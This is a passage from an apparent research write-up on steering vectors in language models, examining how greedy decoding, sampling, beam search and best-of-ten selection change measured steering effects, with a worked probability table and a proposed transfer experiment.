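None of these studies set out to compare decoding methods. The multiple-choice experiments measure logits at a single position and generate no text. Mishra and colleagues used greedy decoding. *Fusion Steering* (2025), a study of factual accuracy, did too, and leaves sampling for future work. Braun and colleagues give length limits for their summaries but no decoding rule. Jafari and colleagues and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* also don't specify one in describing their experiments. Akar varied the steering strength, random seed and suffix length.

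Pres and colleagues show how the decoder can hide the effect of steering. They steered a model towards short-sightedness and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. It wrote that it would prefer "the latter option", although "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%. Words that pointed to the short-sighted choice had a total probability of about 55%, while none of the original model's ten most probable words pointed to it. Another random seed could easily have produced the opposite answer.

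The multiple-choice measure has the same problem. The table shows the probability of the matching answer for two changes in m, assuming the model chooses between only two answers.

| Change in m | Greedy decoding | One sample | At least one of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −0.5 | 0% → 0% | 12% → 38% | 72% → 99% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0% → 100% | 38% → 62% | 99% → 100% |

With greedy decoding, only the second change has an effect, and that effect is as large as possible. With best-of-ten and a scorer that always picks the matching answer, the first change matters much more than the second. A majority vote over many samples would give results like those in the greedy column.

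For a two-way choice, we can calculate all of these results from m, but longer texts require more information. For beam search, we would need the steered scores of all the competing partial texts. Under sampling, each draw may begin differently, so if we used a classifier based on the first few tokens, we would have to average its predictions over several openings to estimate how often steering succeeds.

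Researchers could test directly whether a predictor transfers between decoders by generating texts with greedy decoding, sampling and beam search, using the same prompts, vectors and strengths for each. They could then label the texts, train a predictor on the labels from one decoder, and measure how much accuracy it loses on the others.
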